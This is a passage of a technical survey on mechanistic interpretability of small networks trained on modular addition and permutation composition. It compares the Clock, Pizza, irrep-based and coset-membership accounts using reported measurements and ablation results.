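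"The Clock and the Pizza" calls the rotation algorithm the Clock and attributes to attention the multiplications that yield the point for a + b. The Clock's logit for a candidate answer c is cos ω(a+b−c).

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two input points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway between the centre and the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, on the rim. Both pairs add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each possible sum has its own line, and the region closest to that line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. To find the sum, the network has to double the direction of the midpoint, since twice 7 and twice 1 are both 2 modulo 12.

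Absolute values are enough for this doubling, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (the error is never more than 0.17), and a pair of ReLUs can form an absolute value. The logit becomes

|cos(ω(a−b)/2)| · cos ω(a+b−c).

The first factor is the length of the midpoint vector. It is zero when the inputs are opposite each other, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock face, although the answers are 8 and 10. With squared activations and a shared phase, this factor is squared.

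Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two algorithms with two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The two gradients are the same if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct-answer logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their spread among all pairs. It is low if the distance between the inputs explains most of the variation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

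"The Clock and the Pizza" isolated single circles by keeping only two principal components of the embedding. For the three main circles of Model A, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's did not depend on a − b. Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, so it relies on several circles to correct one another's errors. Model B reached 100% with three circles.

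Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks became Pizzas below a fairly sharp threshold of learned attention and Clocks above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while an attention head still produces only one number for each position. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza even with fully learned attention, though only after several tries.

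The Clock and Pizza algorithms do not account for every network. Some networks had measurements between those of the two, which could mean that they use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the boundary between Clocks and Pizzas describes only these networks. The embeddings of the other 66% formed lines or more complicated curves.

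### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

The formula with |cos t| and |sin t| needs only a few neurons, but trained Pizza networks use many more. Zhong and colleagues analyzed one network without attention and found 44 neurons on its first circle. Each neuron projects the sum of the two input points onto its own line, and its output weight varies roughly like a cosine of twice that line's angle. Together, the neurons approximate the doubled angle much more closely than the short formula does.

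Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, interpret the ReLU layer of such networks as numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under a curve. The variable of integration is the phase. With infinitely many neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons becomes an integral, which has an exact value:

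```
∫ ReLU( cos(ωa+φ) + cos(ωb+φ) ) · cos(ωc+2φ) dφ
        =  4/3 · |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| · cos ω(a+b−c)
```

The Pizza logit follows exactly from writing the preactivation as 2 cos(ω(a−b)/2) · cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ). The linear part of the ReLU integrates to zero, leaving the absolute-value part. The absolute value of a cosine is a sum of waves at even multiples of its angle, and the output weight cos(ωc + 2φ) picks out the wave at twice the angle.

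A finite number of ReLU neurons gives an approximation. With five equally spaced phases, the largest remaining error term is about 5% of the desired term, and with nine it is about 1%. Shifting all the phases by the same amount therefore changes the logits slightly, and the change shrinks as neurons are added. Squared activations had no such error, because squaring a cosine produces no multiples of its frequency above the second.

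### Whether it is one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If c is between 0 and 90 and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, then c must be 10. Each remainder places c in a coset, and only one number in that range lies in both cosets.

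Some neurons test for cosets in this exact sense. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 depends only on the remainder after division by 6, so a neuron with this wave responds equally to all members of a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, there are no such cosets, but two numbers that differ by 6 are neighbours on the circle of frequency 11, because 6 · 11 is −1 modulo 67. The wave is therefore positive on numbers such as 0, ±6 and ±12, and the paper calls such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to some approximate cosets, and the right answer is the number that lies in all of them.

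The paper also bounds how many frequencies this takes. If the logit is a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, m only needs to grow with the logarithm of the modulus p. For p = 113 and six frequencies, the theorem guarantees that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value with probability at least 90%. In the experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with p for Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, but networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding used about p/2 frequencies.

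The main empirical evidence comes from fitting waves to the neurons. In the first layer, the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b fitted almost all neurons well, whatever the architecture. In networks without attention, replacing the neurons with these fitted waves left accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformers, fitting the later layers also required waves in a + b.

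This makes a good case that the architectures share a kind of neuron, but that does not make the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm. The paper compares them to two programs that implement breadth-first search with different data structures. The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. Any cosine wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points on its circle, so every single-frequency neuron meets the definition, however the network uses it.

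Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim about the shape that the preactivations of all first-layer neurons of one frequency form together as a and b vary. If each neuron's phase is the same for a as for b, the preactivations depend only on the sum of the two input points on the circle, and they fill a two-dimensional disc. If the two phases vary independently, the positions of both a and b can be recovered from the preactivations, which form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. These are the two cases of the calculation with squares, where shared phases leave a factor that depends on a − b and independent phases remove it.

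Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs in transformers with constant attention and with learned attention, including the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each of these, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations at the frequency they examined. Networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them formed a torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, they also recorded the inputs that activated each neuron most. In both kinds of transformer, these inputs mostly lay near the diagonal a = b, which indicates shared phases. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the networks that concatenate the embeddings. Counts of holes in the shapes, over 100 seeds for each architecture and depth, were also nearly the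 same for both kinds of transformer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. Their results do count against the idea that attention computes the point for a + b before the neurons act. They also fit Nanda and colleagues' finding that, in a network trained on addition modulo 113, a head divides its attention about equally between a and b, with a correction that depends on the inputs. Without the correction, the head would output the midpoint between the points for a and b, as in the Pizza.

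The theorem about discs and tori assumes neurons without product terms, but the paper's own appendix reports that some neurons in transformers with learned attention do contain a wave in a + b. Gradient symmetricity still mostly separates the two groups, although distance irrelevance does so only weakly. The logits of the original Clock depend much less on a − b than those of the original Pizza, even though both have disc-shaped preactivations. The difference is most plausibly one of degree. Both transformers start from something close to a midpoint, and learned attention adds products that reduce the dependence on a − b by an amount that varies between networks.

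### How one frequency wins within a neuron

At the start of training, a neuron's weights are random and contain every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how one of them takes over, for squared activations, small initial weights and training on the complete table. As long as the weights are small, the neurons hardly influence one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. Let α be the strength of one frequency in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Up to small errors, these quantities change over time as

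```
α′  =   2p · αβ · cos D
β′  =    p · α² · cos D
D′  =  − p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D
```

When D is near zero, both strengths grow, and each speeds up the growth of the other. If the two strengths start out equal, D moves towards zero, and it tends to move faster when β is larger. An exact relation between growth and alignment implies that sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value by the time β has doubled. A frequency that starts with D above 90° first shrinks while its phases turn, which delays its growth.

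Small initial advantages become large ones. Once the phases agree, α approaches √2 · β and the growth rate of β is proportional to β². If one of two aligned frequencies starts out 10% stronger than the other, it is eleven times as strong by the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency dominates. If all frequencies start out equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates.

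The same analysis suggests why the phases end up balanced. They start out random, and alignment only ties each neuron's output phase to its input phase. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, input phases that start evenly spread stay evenly spread. The neurons' unwanted terms can therefore cancel without any force pushing the neurons apart, but this requires enough neurons, because a few random phases will not be balanced.

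This derivation expresses the weights in terms of frequencies from the start, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the frequencies from the training data. For a fixed a, the table pairs every b with b + a, which is a shift by a. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors, the waves of the Fourier basis, so the leading terms of the gradient treat each frequency separately. Wang, Yao and colleagues use separate weights for the two inputs and show that in a growing neuron the two input phases come to add up to the output phase, as the nine-neuron example assumed.

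In Wang and colleagues' account, weight decay acts as a threshold, so a neuron grows only if its fastest-growing frequency starts to grow rapidly before weight decay has shrunk the neuron too far. They tested several strengths of weight decay on networks for which 10% of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels, including the random ones, and got none of the test examples right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned to add but still memorised the random labels. At 0.0005 it added correctly and ignored them, and at 0.001 training did not converge. In the networks that learned to add, most neurons had shrunk to almost nothing, and the few that grew had nearly all their strength in one frequency.

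## Composing permutations of five objects with matrices

Two rotations of a plane give the same result in either order, so they cannot tell the permutation ts from st. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained on permutations carry out the rotation algorithm with larger matrices. Their version, which they call group composition via representations, works for any finite group. With an irrep ρ, it has three steps:

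1. The embeddings look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights contain ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate c, and the logit of c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals χ(abc⁻¹).

As in the rotation algorithm, step 1 is a lookup table and step 3 needs only fixed weights. Step 3 can use fixed weights because the trace of a product XY is the sum of all the terms xᵢⱼyⱼᵢ. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

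### Why the right answer scores highest

The correct answer, ab, scores χ(e) = d, which is the highest possible score because a character is largest at the identity. Another candidate c scores d only if all eigenvalues of ρ(abc⁻¹) are 1. Some power of this matrix is the identity, so it is diagonalisable over the complex numbers and must itself be the identity if all its eigenvalues are 1. A wrong answer c therefore ties with ab if ρ(c) = ρ(ab), and otherwise scores lower.

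A representation is faithful if different group elements have different matrices. With a faithful irrep, no other candidate ties with ab for the highest score, so one faithful irrep is enough to solve the task. In S5, the irreps of dimension four, five and six are faithful. The sign irrep is not, and by itself it gives the same score to all 60 candidates with the right parity. A network can also add the scores from several irreps with positive weights. Each irrep's score is highest at ab, so the sum is too.

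For addition modulo p, the three steps are the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer, and the trace is 2 cos ω(a+b−c). Their quadratic formulas for single neurons also fit this description. With redundant terms removed, each formula is a constant plus the cosine and sine of the angles for a, b and a + b. These cosines and sines are the distinct entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab).

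### A product of two permutations of three objects

The two-dimensional irrep of S3 acts on the plane of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. With (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) as axes, the swap s of the first two places and the swap t of the last two have the matrices

```
ρ(s)  =  [ −1   1 ]        ρ(t)  =  [ 1    0 ]
         [  0   1 ]                 [ 1   −1 ]
```

For example, s turns (1, −1, 0) into (−1, 1, 0), which is −1 times the first axis, so the first column of ρ(s) is (−1, 0). If the inputs are a = t and b = s, step 2 gives

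```
ρ(t)ρ(s)  =  [ 1    0 ] [ −1   1 ]   =   [ −1   1 ]   =   ρ(ts)
             [ 1   −1 ] [  0   1 ]       [ −1   0 ]
```

In step 3, the network multiplies this matrix by ρ(c⁻¹) for each of the six candidates and takes the trace. For c = s, which is its own inverse, the product ρ(ts)ρ(s) is ρ(t), whose trace is 1 − 1 = 0. The complete scores are:

| Candidate c | e | s | t | sts | ts | st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
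| abc⁻¹ | ts | t | tst | s | e | st |
| Trace in the two-dimensional irrep | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer, ts, has the highest trace, and st, the product in the wrong order, has one of the lowest. Swapping the inputs swaps these two scores. The sign irrep scores the three even permutations e, ts and st equally, but it helps rule out the odd ones. Adding the two rows increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

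### The network trained on S5

Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail. If it follows the algorithm, its logits should be a weighted sum of characters χ(abc⁻¹). They tested this without looking at the weights, by computing the cosine similarity between the logits for all 120³ combinations of a, b and c and the values of each character. The similarity was 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign character and zero for the others. Since characters of different irreps are orthogonal, the squares of these similarities add up, so the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits.

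The character values suggest why the network uses both the standard and sign irreps. With the standard irrep alone, the right answer scores 4, and the ten answers that differ from it by a single swap score 2. A swap is an odd permutation, so adding the sign character raises the right answer's score and lowers the scores of these ten rivals. In the proportions the network uses, the closest rivals are then the twenty answers that differ from the right one by a cycle of three objects. If the weight of the standard character stays the same, the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

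The weights are also concentrated in these two irreps. In the embeddings, the standard irrep accounts for 93.0% and the sign irrep for 6.95%, compared with about 13% and 1% in random weights. Each embedding has rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 from the standard irrep and 1 from the sign irrep. The output weights are slightly less concentrated, with 84.5% in the standard irrep, 9.6% in the sign irrep and 6.0% elsewhere. Of the 128 neurons, 119 use only the standard irrep from both inputs, 7 use only the sign irrep, and 2 never activate.

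Chughtai and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the calculation. Assigning equal probability to all 120 answers would give a loss of about 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) directions from the activations | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) direction from the activations | 0.0009 |
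| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Keep only the part of the output weights outside the two irreps | 4.80 |

The network depends on the standard irrep. Without the sign irrep it still answers well, though its loss is several hundred times higher. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the activations did not change the loss, so the output relies only on the part of the activations that depends on the product ab.

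Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they first projected the activations onto the 16 functions that make up ρ(ab), and a linear change of basis then recovers the matrices whenever all 16 functions are present. The map from these 16 directions to the logits is more informative. In the basis of matrix entries, it has the sparse and uniform pattern of a trace, with each entry of ρ(ab) multiplying one entry of ρ(c⁻¹).

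The network learned the sign irrep around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000, long before the test loss dropped. With another random seed, the test loss fell after the network had learned the standard irrep, levelled off, and fell again after it had learned the irrep 5b around epoch 100,000.

### Seven groups and two architectures

To test how general these results are, Chughtai and colleagues trained both this architecture and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. C113 and C118 are addition modulo 113 and 118. D59 and D61 contain the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. S6 contains all permutations of six objects, and A5 contains the 60 even permutations of five. The researchers counted an irrep as learned if the similarity between its character and the logits was above 0.005.

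| Group | Elements | Irreps learned without attention | Irreps learned by transformers | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% |
| C118 | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–99% |
| D59 | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 46–68% |
| D61 | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 41–59% |
| S5 | 120 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% |
| S6 | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–66% |
| A5 | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 25–63% |

In every network, the learned irreps accounted for at least 90% of the embeddings and of the output weights. Removing their ρ(ab) directions raised the loss on the training examples to 5 or more. But the characters explain the logits much less well outside the cyclic groups. They explain a larger share in the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail than in any of the other 39 non-cyclic networks, where the highest share is 73%. The lowest, 25%, is in an A5 transformer that had not fully learned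 the task. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to the ReLUs, which produce terms besides ρ(ab) that the output weights cannot completely separate.

When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the ρ(ab) directions of the learned irreps, the loss fell in all eight S5 networks but rose in 14 of the 16 cyclic-group networks. In one C118 transformer, it rose from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.01. The discarded directions contribute to the answer in those 14 networks, even though the characters explain almost all the variance of the logits.

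Networks without attention contain fewer separate circuits than their long lists of frequencies suggest. One C118 network learned the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, as well as 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56. The last six are the doubles of the first six (twice 49 is 98, which is the same irrep as 20 because 98 + 20 = 118). A ReLU adds multiples of a wave's frequency, so at least some of these irreps are probably overtones of others.

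### Weak and strong universality

Mechanistic interpretability often relies on the universality hypothesis, that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. If it holds, researchers can study one small network and expect to find the same parts in others. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which all similarly trained networks contain the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the networks share underlying principles but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In this task, the features are irreps and the circuits are the weights that compute with them.

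Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random seeds. Most learned the sign and standard irreps. The irreps standard ⊗ sign, 5a and 5b appeared less often, at about the same rate as each other, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Networks most often learned two irreps, but some learned more. The researchers conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. The network they had reverse-engineered contained only two of the six possible circuits, so they recommend studying many networks and compiling a "periodic table" of features.

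They had expected the networks to prefer low-dimensional irreps. Since the lowest dimension of a faithful irrep of S5 is four, they predicted that the networks would use only irreps of dimension four or less and choose at random between the two of dimension four. The networks often used five-dimensional irreps as well, and they preferred the standard irrep to standard ⊗ sign. On its own, standard ⊗ sign is the better choice for weights of a given size. Its character is −2 at a single swap, so the right answer leads by 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. Much of this advantage disappears once a network also has the sign irrep, which raises the standard irrep's lead to 3. A later explanation of the preference is based on the number of vectors that each irrep permutes among themselves.

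Dimension did not determine the order of learning either. The S5 networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, even those that later failed to generalise, but two networks trained on A5 learned a five-dimensional irrep before any three-dimensional one. Some narrow S5 networks replaced the sign irrep late in training with a larger one that generalised better. Chughtai and colleagues concede that smaller irreps tend, at least statistically, to appear more often. The choice of irreps was also less arbitrary for S6, where all eight networks learned the same five-dimensional irrep, usually with others.

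Later theoretical work has found effects of dimension in both directions. *Sequential Group Composition* proves that networks with polynomial activations and very small initial weights tend to learn low-dimensional irreps first. For products of two elements with one-hot inputs, the measure that decides which real irrep is learned next is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the irrep's dimension. Relative to its value for the sign irrep, the measure is 0.5 for the standard irrep of S5 and 0.45 for a five-dimensional one. The preference grows with the number of elements in the product, and for two it is weak enough to explain why Chughtai and colleagues had trouble detecting it. In an experiment on the symmetries of a triangle, a group with the same structure as S3, the delay between learning the sign and learning the two-dimensional irrep increased as predicted when the products grew from two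 to five elements.

He and colleagues observed the opposite tendency in networks with squared activations trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, where more neurons settled on irreps of higher dimension. They attribute this to the initial weights, since a random list of weights contains more of a large irrep than of a small one. The two results are compatible because one concerns the order of learning and the other the share of neurons. But neither explains why the 50 S5 networks never used the six-dimensional irrep, which has the largest share of random weights. Levine lists as an open problem the probability that a network learns each irrep, given its width and weight decay, and says a theorem would have to explain the data in Chughtai and colleagues' tables.

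### How a ReLU layer could multiply matrices

The least understood part of the algorithm is step 2. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read the multiplication directly from the neurons. If x is the sign of a and y is the sign of b, then

```
2xy  =  ReLU(x+y) + ReLU(−x−y) − ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(−x+y)
```

Four neurons can compute this product exactly, but the network has seven. Four of the seven activate when the signs agree, and their output weights favour even candidates. The other three activate when the signs differ, and their output weights favour odd candidates.

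Each sign neuron is active for only one of the four combinations of signs. For example, if a neuron responds only when both permutations are even, its activation is proportional to 1 + x + y + xy, where x and y are the signs of a and b. Its variance therefore has three equal parts, which depend on a alone, on b alone and on the product ab. The measured shares are 33.3% each.

The 119 standard neurons are harder to interpret. The entries of ρ(a) explain 39.6% of their variance and those of ρ(b) explain 37.1%, but those of ρ(ab) explain only 11.3%. None of the three explains the remaining 12.1%. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that this residual is a by-product of approximating a matrix product with a single layer of ReLUs. Removing the residual did not harm the network's performance, but they did not derive it from any mechanism.

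They suggest that the layer might build the matrix product from products of individual entries. In a suitable basis, the entries of the standard matrices are all 0, 1 or −1, and the formula for signs also holds when x or y is 0. However, the number of neurons is an obstacle. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 products of entries, so at four neurons per product the network would need 256 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues expected it to use a more efficient method, such as Strassen's algorithm. But applying Strassen's algorithm twice still takes 49 products, or 196 neurons at the same rate, and it multiplies sums of entries, for which the formula is not always exact.

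*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) criticises the account for treating the ReLU step as a black box. The ablations cannot show how this step works, because they would probably give similar results for other mechanisms. If a network identifies ab and writes its answer with the standard irrep, its activations must vary with the entries of ρ(ab). Removing the activation directions that encode these entries would destroy the answer, however the neurons had produced them. Stander and colleagues repeated the experiments on S5 and found no evidence that the layer multiplies matrices for any irrep except the sign.

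## The same permutation networks read as tests of coset membership

Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman began by studying the weights of permutation networks in terms of irreps, as Chughtai and colleagues had done. They changed their minds after plotting the preactivations of single neurons. Most neurons take only a few distinct values, and the permutations that share a value form a coset. They concluded that the networks use each neuron to test whether the product ab lies in a certain coset and combine the results through the output weights, rather than multiplying matrices.

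They trained 128 networks with 128 neurons each on S5, and 100 networks with 256 neurons each on S6. Each neuron's preactivation is L(a) + R(b), where L and R are the neuron's functions of the left input a and the right input b.

### A neuron for the sign

The simplest case is a neuron with L(a) = sgn(a) and R(b) = −sgn(b), where sgn is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

| a | b | L(a) + R(b) | Activation | Product ab |
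|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

If the neuron fires, the product is odd. If it outputs 0, the product is even in two of three equally common cases, because the ReLU turns both 0 and −2 into 0. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in the remaining odd case, so the two neurons together distinguish odd products from even ones without error. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign.

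The two accounts agree about these neurons. The matrices of the sign irrep are single numbers, 1 and −1, so multiplying them is the same calculation as working out which coset the product is in.

### A neuron for object 5 in first place

The subgroup of even permutations is a special case, because the cosets of a and b always determine the coset of ab. The only other subgroups of S5 with this property are the one-element subgroup and the whole group. For example, the subgroup H₁ of the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in first place lacks it. If a and b are both outside H₁, ab may be inside or outside it.

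According to Stander and colleagues, the networks solve this problem by using one subgroup for a and another for b. Let H₅ be the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in fifth place, and let τ be the swap of the first and fifth places. Then τH₁τ = H₅, so H₁ and H₅ are conjugate subgroups. Multiplying by τ on the left gives H₁τ = τH₅, so a right coset of H₁ is also a left coset of H₅. This coset contains the 24 permutations that put object 5 in first place, which Stander and colleagues write as σ(1) = 5.

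Their example is a neuron that tests for this shared coset. In the product ab, b acts first and puts object 5 in some place j. Then a moves whatever is in some place k to first place. Object 5 ends up in first place exactly when j = k. Each value of k corresponds to a right coset of H₁, and each value of j to a left coset of H₅. The neuron assigns them these values:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
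|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a), if a moves this place to the front | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b), if b puts object 5 in this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The preactivation is 2(j − k), which is zero only if j = k. Suppose b turns 12345 into 31254. Object 5 is in fourth place, so R(b) = 2. If a swaps the first and fourth places, L(a) is −2, so the two values cancel, and the product is 51234, with object 5 in front. If a swaps the first two places instead, L(a) is 2, so the neuron fires with strength 4, and the product is 13254.

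There are 25 equally common combinations of j and k. The preactivation is zero in five of them, positive in ten and negative in ten. The neuron therefore fires in ten combinations, and object 5 is not in first place in any of them. It is silent in the other 15, and object 5 is in first place in only five of these. As with the sign, a second neuron with values −L and −R recovers the lost information. Together the two neurons produce 2|j − k|, which is zero exactly when the product lies in the shared coset.

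### How 25 tests identify a permutation

S5 has 25 tests of this kind, one for each combination of a place and an object. Their results together determine the product, since a permutation is an assignment of objects to places.

The output weights can turn these results into an answer. When the test for object 5 in first place fires, its output weights lower the scores of the 24 candidates with object 5 in first place, relative to the other 96. The test never penalises the right answer, because it doesn't fire when the right answer is one of those 24. A wrong candidate differs from the right answer in at least two places, so at least two tests penalise it. If the product is 51234, for example, the tests for object 1 in first place and object 5 in second place both penalise the candidate 15234.

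With two neurons for each test, the calculation takes 50 neurons. Unlike multiplying the standard matrices entry by entry, it fits easily into a hidden layer of 128. Stander and colleagues studied the output weights and report that the networks perform almost exactly this calculation.

The networks also use other subgroups. The first coset neuron the researchers recognised had nearly constant values on each coset of a subgroup with 20 elements. Given enough neurons, tests based on any subgroup other than the even permutations could solve the whole task. Every network had at least a few neurons for subgroups like H₁ and H₅, and many networks used several kinds of subgroup, some in only one or two neurons.

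### Measuring coset concentration

To find the subgroup that fits a neuron best, Stander and colleagues define the coset concentration of a function f on the group with respect to a subgroup H:

```
C_H(f)  =  (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H)  /  (variance of f on the whole group)
```

If f is constant on every coset, C_H(f) is 0. The sign function, for example, scores 0 for the subgroup of even permutations but 5 for H₁, because each of H₁'s five cosets has as many even permutations as odd ones and therefore the same variance as the whole group. Since H₁ has five cosets, a score below 1 means the average variance within a coset is less than a fifth of the total. The one-element subgroup always scores 0, so including it would make the measure meaningless.

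S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to try them all. Across the S5 and S6 networks, more than 99.2% of the neurons had a lowest score below 1, and the great majority of these scored below 10⁻⁶. During training, one neuron's score for the 20-element subgroup fell from 2.96 after 100,000 steps to less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. In a typical network, the median score dropped from about 1 to almost zero as the loss on unseen products fell.

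Stander and colleagues then removed the neurons that fitted cosets least well. Removing neurons with a score of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two fell to 98% and 99%. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, but accuracy stayed at 100% in at least three quarters of the networks. At 10⁻⁷, many networks failed, although the median accuracy was still 100%. The networks therefore rely mainly on neurons that are almost exactly constant on cosets. Removing neurons doesn't establish how the remaining ones work together, which the researchers investigated by changing the calculation itself.

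### Interventions on S5 and on addition modulo 53

If the left and right values must cancel for products in the shared coset, reversing the sign of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin the network's answers. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then separate zero from both positive and negative sums. Adding noise with a positive mean to the hidden layer should do more damage than adding noise with a negative mean, because positive noise activates neurons that should be silent. Stander and colleagues confirmed all these predictions.

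In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, so its networks cannot test for membership in cosets like those of H₁. The table gives average accuracies and losses, and N(m, s) is normally distributed noise with mean m and spread s.

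| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the signs of both L and R | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of L | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of R | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
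| Add noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Add noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The losses for addition start out higher because Wu and colleagues trained those networks for fewer steps, but nearly every intervention has the same effect on both groups. Swapping the embeddings harms even the addition networks, although a + b = b + a, because they learned different weights for the two inputs. In S5, where order matters, the swap would harm almost any algorithm.

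Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value improves both kinds of network because it roughly doubles the logits, an effect unrelated to cosets. As in the addition networks with balanced phases, the ½x part of the ReLU largely cancels across the neurons, leaving ½|x|. Doubling the logits of a network that is already right on almost every input roughly squares its small loss. The square of 0.0711 is 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. For S5, the square is 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the measured value. Reversing both signs does no harm because it changes only the sign of ½x, which largely cancels.

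These interventions did not refute the coset account, though they could have, but they provide little support for it because they give similar results where it cannot be true. A looser version of the account might still cover addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* concludes from its approximate cosets that networks for cyclic and permutation groups work in the same way. But its experiments also showed a difference. For composite moduli, where exact cosets exist, networks often learned only one frequency that uses them, alongside others that do not. In permutation networks, Stander and colleagues measured near-zero variances within cosets, a much stricter pattern than an approximate coset.

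### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. The clearest case is the resemblance between the logits and characters. Suppose that each test that fires takes one point from the candidates it rules out. A candidate c then loses a point for every place in which its object differs from that of ab, so its score is the number of places in which they agree, minus 5. The number of agreements is the trace of the permutation matrix of abc⁻¹, which is one more than the standard character χ(abc⁻¹). Counting shared cosets and multiplying matrices therefore give the same logits, up to a constant. In the example, the penalties range from 2 to 8 instead of all being 1, so the logits would follow the character less exactly. Chughtai and colleagues also found only an imperfect match. Stander and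 colleagues prove a more general link between coset counts and irreps for subgroups whose cosets involve just one irrep besides the trivial one.

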